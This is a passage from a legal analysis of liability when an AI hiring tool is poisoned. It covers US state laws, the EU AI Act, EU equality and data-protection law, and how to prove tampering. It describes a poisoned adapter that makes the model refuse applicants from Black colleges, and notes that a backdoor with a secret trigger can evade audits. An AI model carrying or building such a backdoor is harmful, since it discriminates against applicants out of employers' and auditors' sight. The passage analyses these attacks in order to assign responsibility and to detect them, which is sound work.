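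Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes this as one of several state laws that have filled the gap left by the federal government. Because the ban covers effects, an applicant would not need to show that the employer knew the AI had been poisoned.

**Colorado** passed an AI discrimination law in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The new law requires disclosures and gives some rejected applicants a right to human review. It drops the original duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes.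 Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, so an applicant would have to sue under general discrimination law. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the new law also voids contract clauses that protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of such tools. A vendor and an employer could still argue over whose act it was if the discrimination resulted from an outsider poisoning the data.

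**New York City** has, since July 2023, enforced a law requiring an annual independent bias audit and notice to candidates. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. Employers must publish the results but need not reach any particular ratio. If the vendor installed the poisoned adapter just after an audit, the next audit could be almost a year away. Mills reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's complaint handling and reviews under the law ineffective.

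Connecticut has gone furthest in limiting employers' defenses. Since October 1, 2026, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The rule clearly bars the argument that the AI made the decision, but it is less clear whether it also bars the argument that someone sabotaged the AI. No court appears to have decided this.

### The European Union's AI Act

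The AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Most duties fall on the "provider", here the vendor, while the employer is the "deployer". Article 10 requires the provider to document where its training, validation and testing data came from, examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Under strict conditions, the provider may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, since comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them.

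Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their outputs. It names data poisoning and "model poisoning", which it describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks.

Neither article fits the adapter case perfectly. The vendor never saw the data used to train the adapter, so it could argue that Article 10 covers only the datasets it used itself. If it added the finished adapter without further training, it could also argue that the adapter wasn't a component "used in training". A regulator would probably reply that the general duty of resilience covers any known way of tampering with a model, and that the vendor should have tested a component from an unknown source. But Article 15 requires only appropriate protection, so a successful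 attack would not by itself prove a violation.

These duties do not yet apply to hiring tools. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. Companies that violate the duties after these dates can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. The fines don't go to the applicant, who would have to seek compensation under another law.

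### European equality and data-protection law

EU equality law already applies, and it requires no proof of intent. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

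An employer may be liable even if it was not at fault. In *Dekker* (1990), a case about a pregnant job applicant, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer that breaches the ban on sex discrimination is liable without proof of fault. The same reasoning probably extends to race discrimination, although the court has not applied it to a sabotaged tool.

Finding the facts is harder for a rejected applicant, because the court held in *Meister* (2012) that applicants have no general right to learn whom the employer hired or why. But a national court deciding whether to presume discrimination can consider an employer's refusal to give any information.

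The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the applicant more help. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A hiring score that a recruiter follows almost automatically could count for the same reason. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a person subject to such a decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. In the adapter case, an accurate explanation would reveal that the tool had no summary to assess.

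The closest European ruling on the liability of attacked organizations involves a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed the data of millions of people. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that an organization can't avoid paying compensation under the GDPR merely because a third party caused the harm, and must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event. The court also held that a successful hack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. It is reasonable to argue that the ruling extends to poisoned models, but this isn't settled law because the case concerned stolen data rather than a biased decision.

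The EU's new product-liability rules, which cover software put on the market after December 9, 2026, provide compensation for harm such as injury and property damage, but not for discrimination alone. They would therefore help an injured patient more than a rejected applicant.

### Should an employer pay for an attack on its tool?

The argument for holding the employer liable is that the applicant lost an interview and had no way to protect themselves, while the employer chose the tool and saved money by using it. The employer can also demand tests, buy insurance and negotiate with the vendor. If sabotage were a complete defense, employers would have less reason to look for it, and any employer with a biased tool could blame an untraceable hacker. Lin made a similar argument for holding vendors liable, warning that companies could otherwise escape liability by handing decisions to someone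 else or to AI.

Employers can reply that liability deters nothing if they could not have found the attack. They rarely see a model's training data, and a small firm has no way to inspect an adapter inside a vendor's product. Even a careful audit can miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. Employers who fear liability for any racial gap in outcomes might also adjust their results by race, the danger the Office of Legal Counsel emphasizes. The people who lost places could then claim intentional discrimination.

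The employer's argument is weak in the adapter case, because a paired audit that swapped colleges, or a search for apologies in the summaries, could have revealed the poison. The argument is much stronger for a backdoor with a secret trigger. Even then, it is a better argument against punishing the employer than against giving the applicant a fair second review. A second review costs little and does not imply that the employer did anything wrong. Title VII already separates punishment from reconsideration to some extent, because punitive damages require intent and an order to reconsider an application does not.

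Of the two companies, the vendor is usually better placed to prevent the attack, because it chose the adapter and can test it once for all its customers. That supports making the vendor bear most of the cost in the end, but it doesn't require the applicant to work out which company was more careless before getting a remedy.

### What it would take to prove poisoning

The applicant can win without proving an attack, but the companies may want to prove one to show that they had no discriminatory intent or to recover money from a supplier. To do so, they would need the exact adapter, base model, prompts and settings that the employer used. A routine update could destroy this evidence.

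An expert could then run the same applications with and without the adapter. A gap that appeared only with the adapter wouldn't prove an attack, because the adapter could have learned its bias from ordinary records. The best evidence of intent would be the training data, which might contain pairs of résumés that were identical except for the college, with a refusal for only one of them. Probably only the attacker has that data. Without it, a refusal that affects only Black colleges would suggest deliberate design but not prove it. CrowdStrike couldn't determine the cause of DeepSeek-R1's selective refusals either.

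An individual applicant also has to show that the adapter affected their own result. Of the 430 Black applicants the employer rejected, a clean tool would have selected 30, so a rejected Black applicant picked at random has only a 7% chance of having lost an interview because of the poison. Running the applicant's résumé through the tool with and without the adapter would largely settle the question, provided the employer kept the résumé and the tool gives consistent results.

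Getting access to the evidence may be the hardest part. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the Workday case refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. A vendor that had discovered the gap through such testing could perhaps also keep its findings secret. But privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so the applicant could still ask the court for access to the tool and have an expert repeat the tests. If the vendor wanted to cite its own tests as a defense, it would generally have to disclose them.
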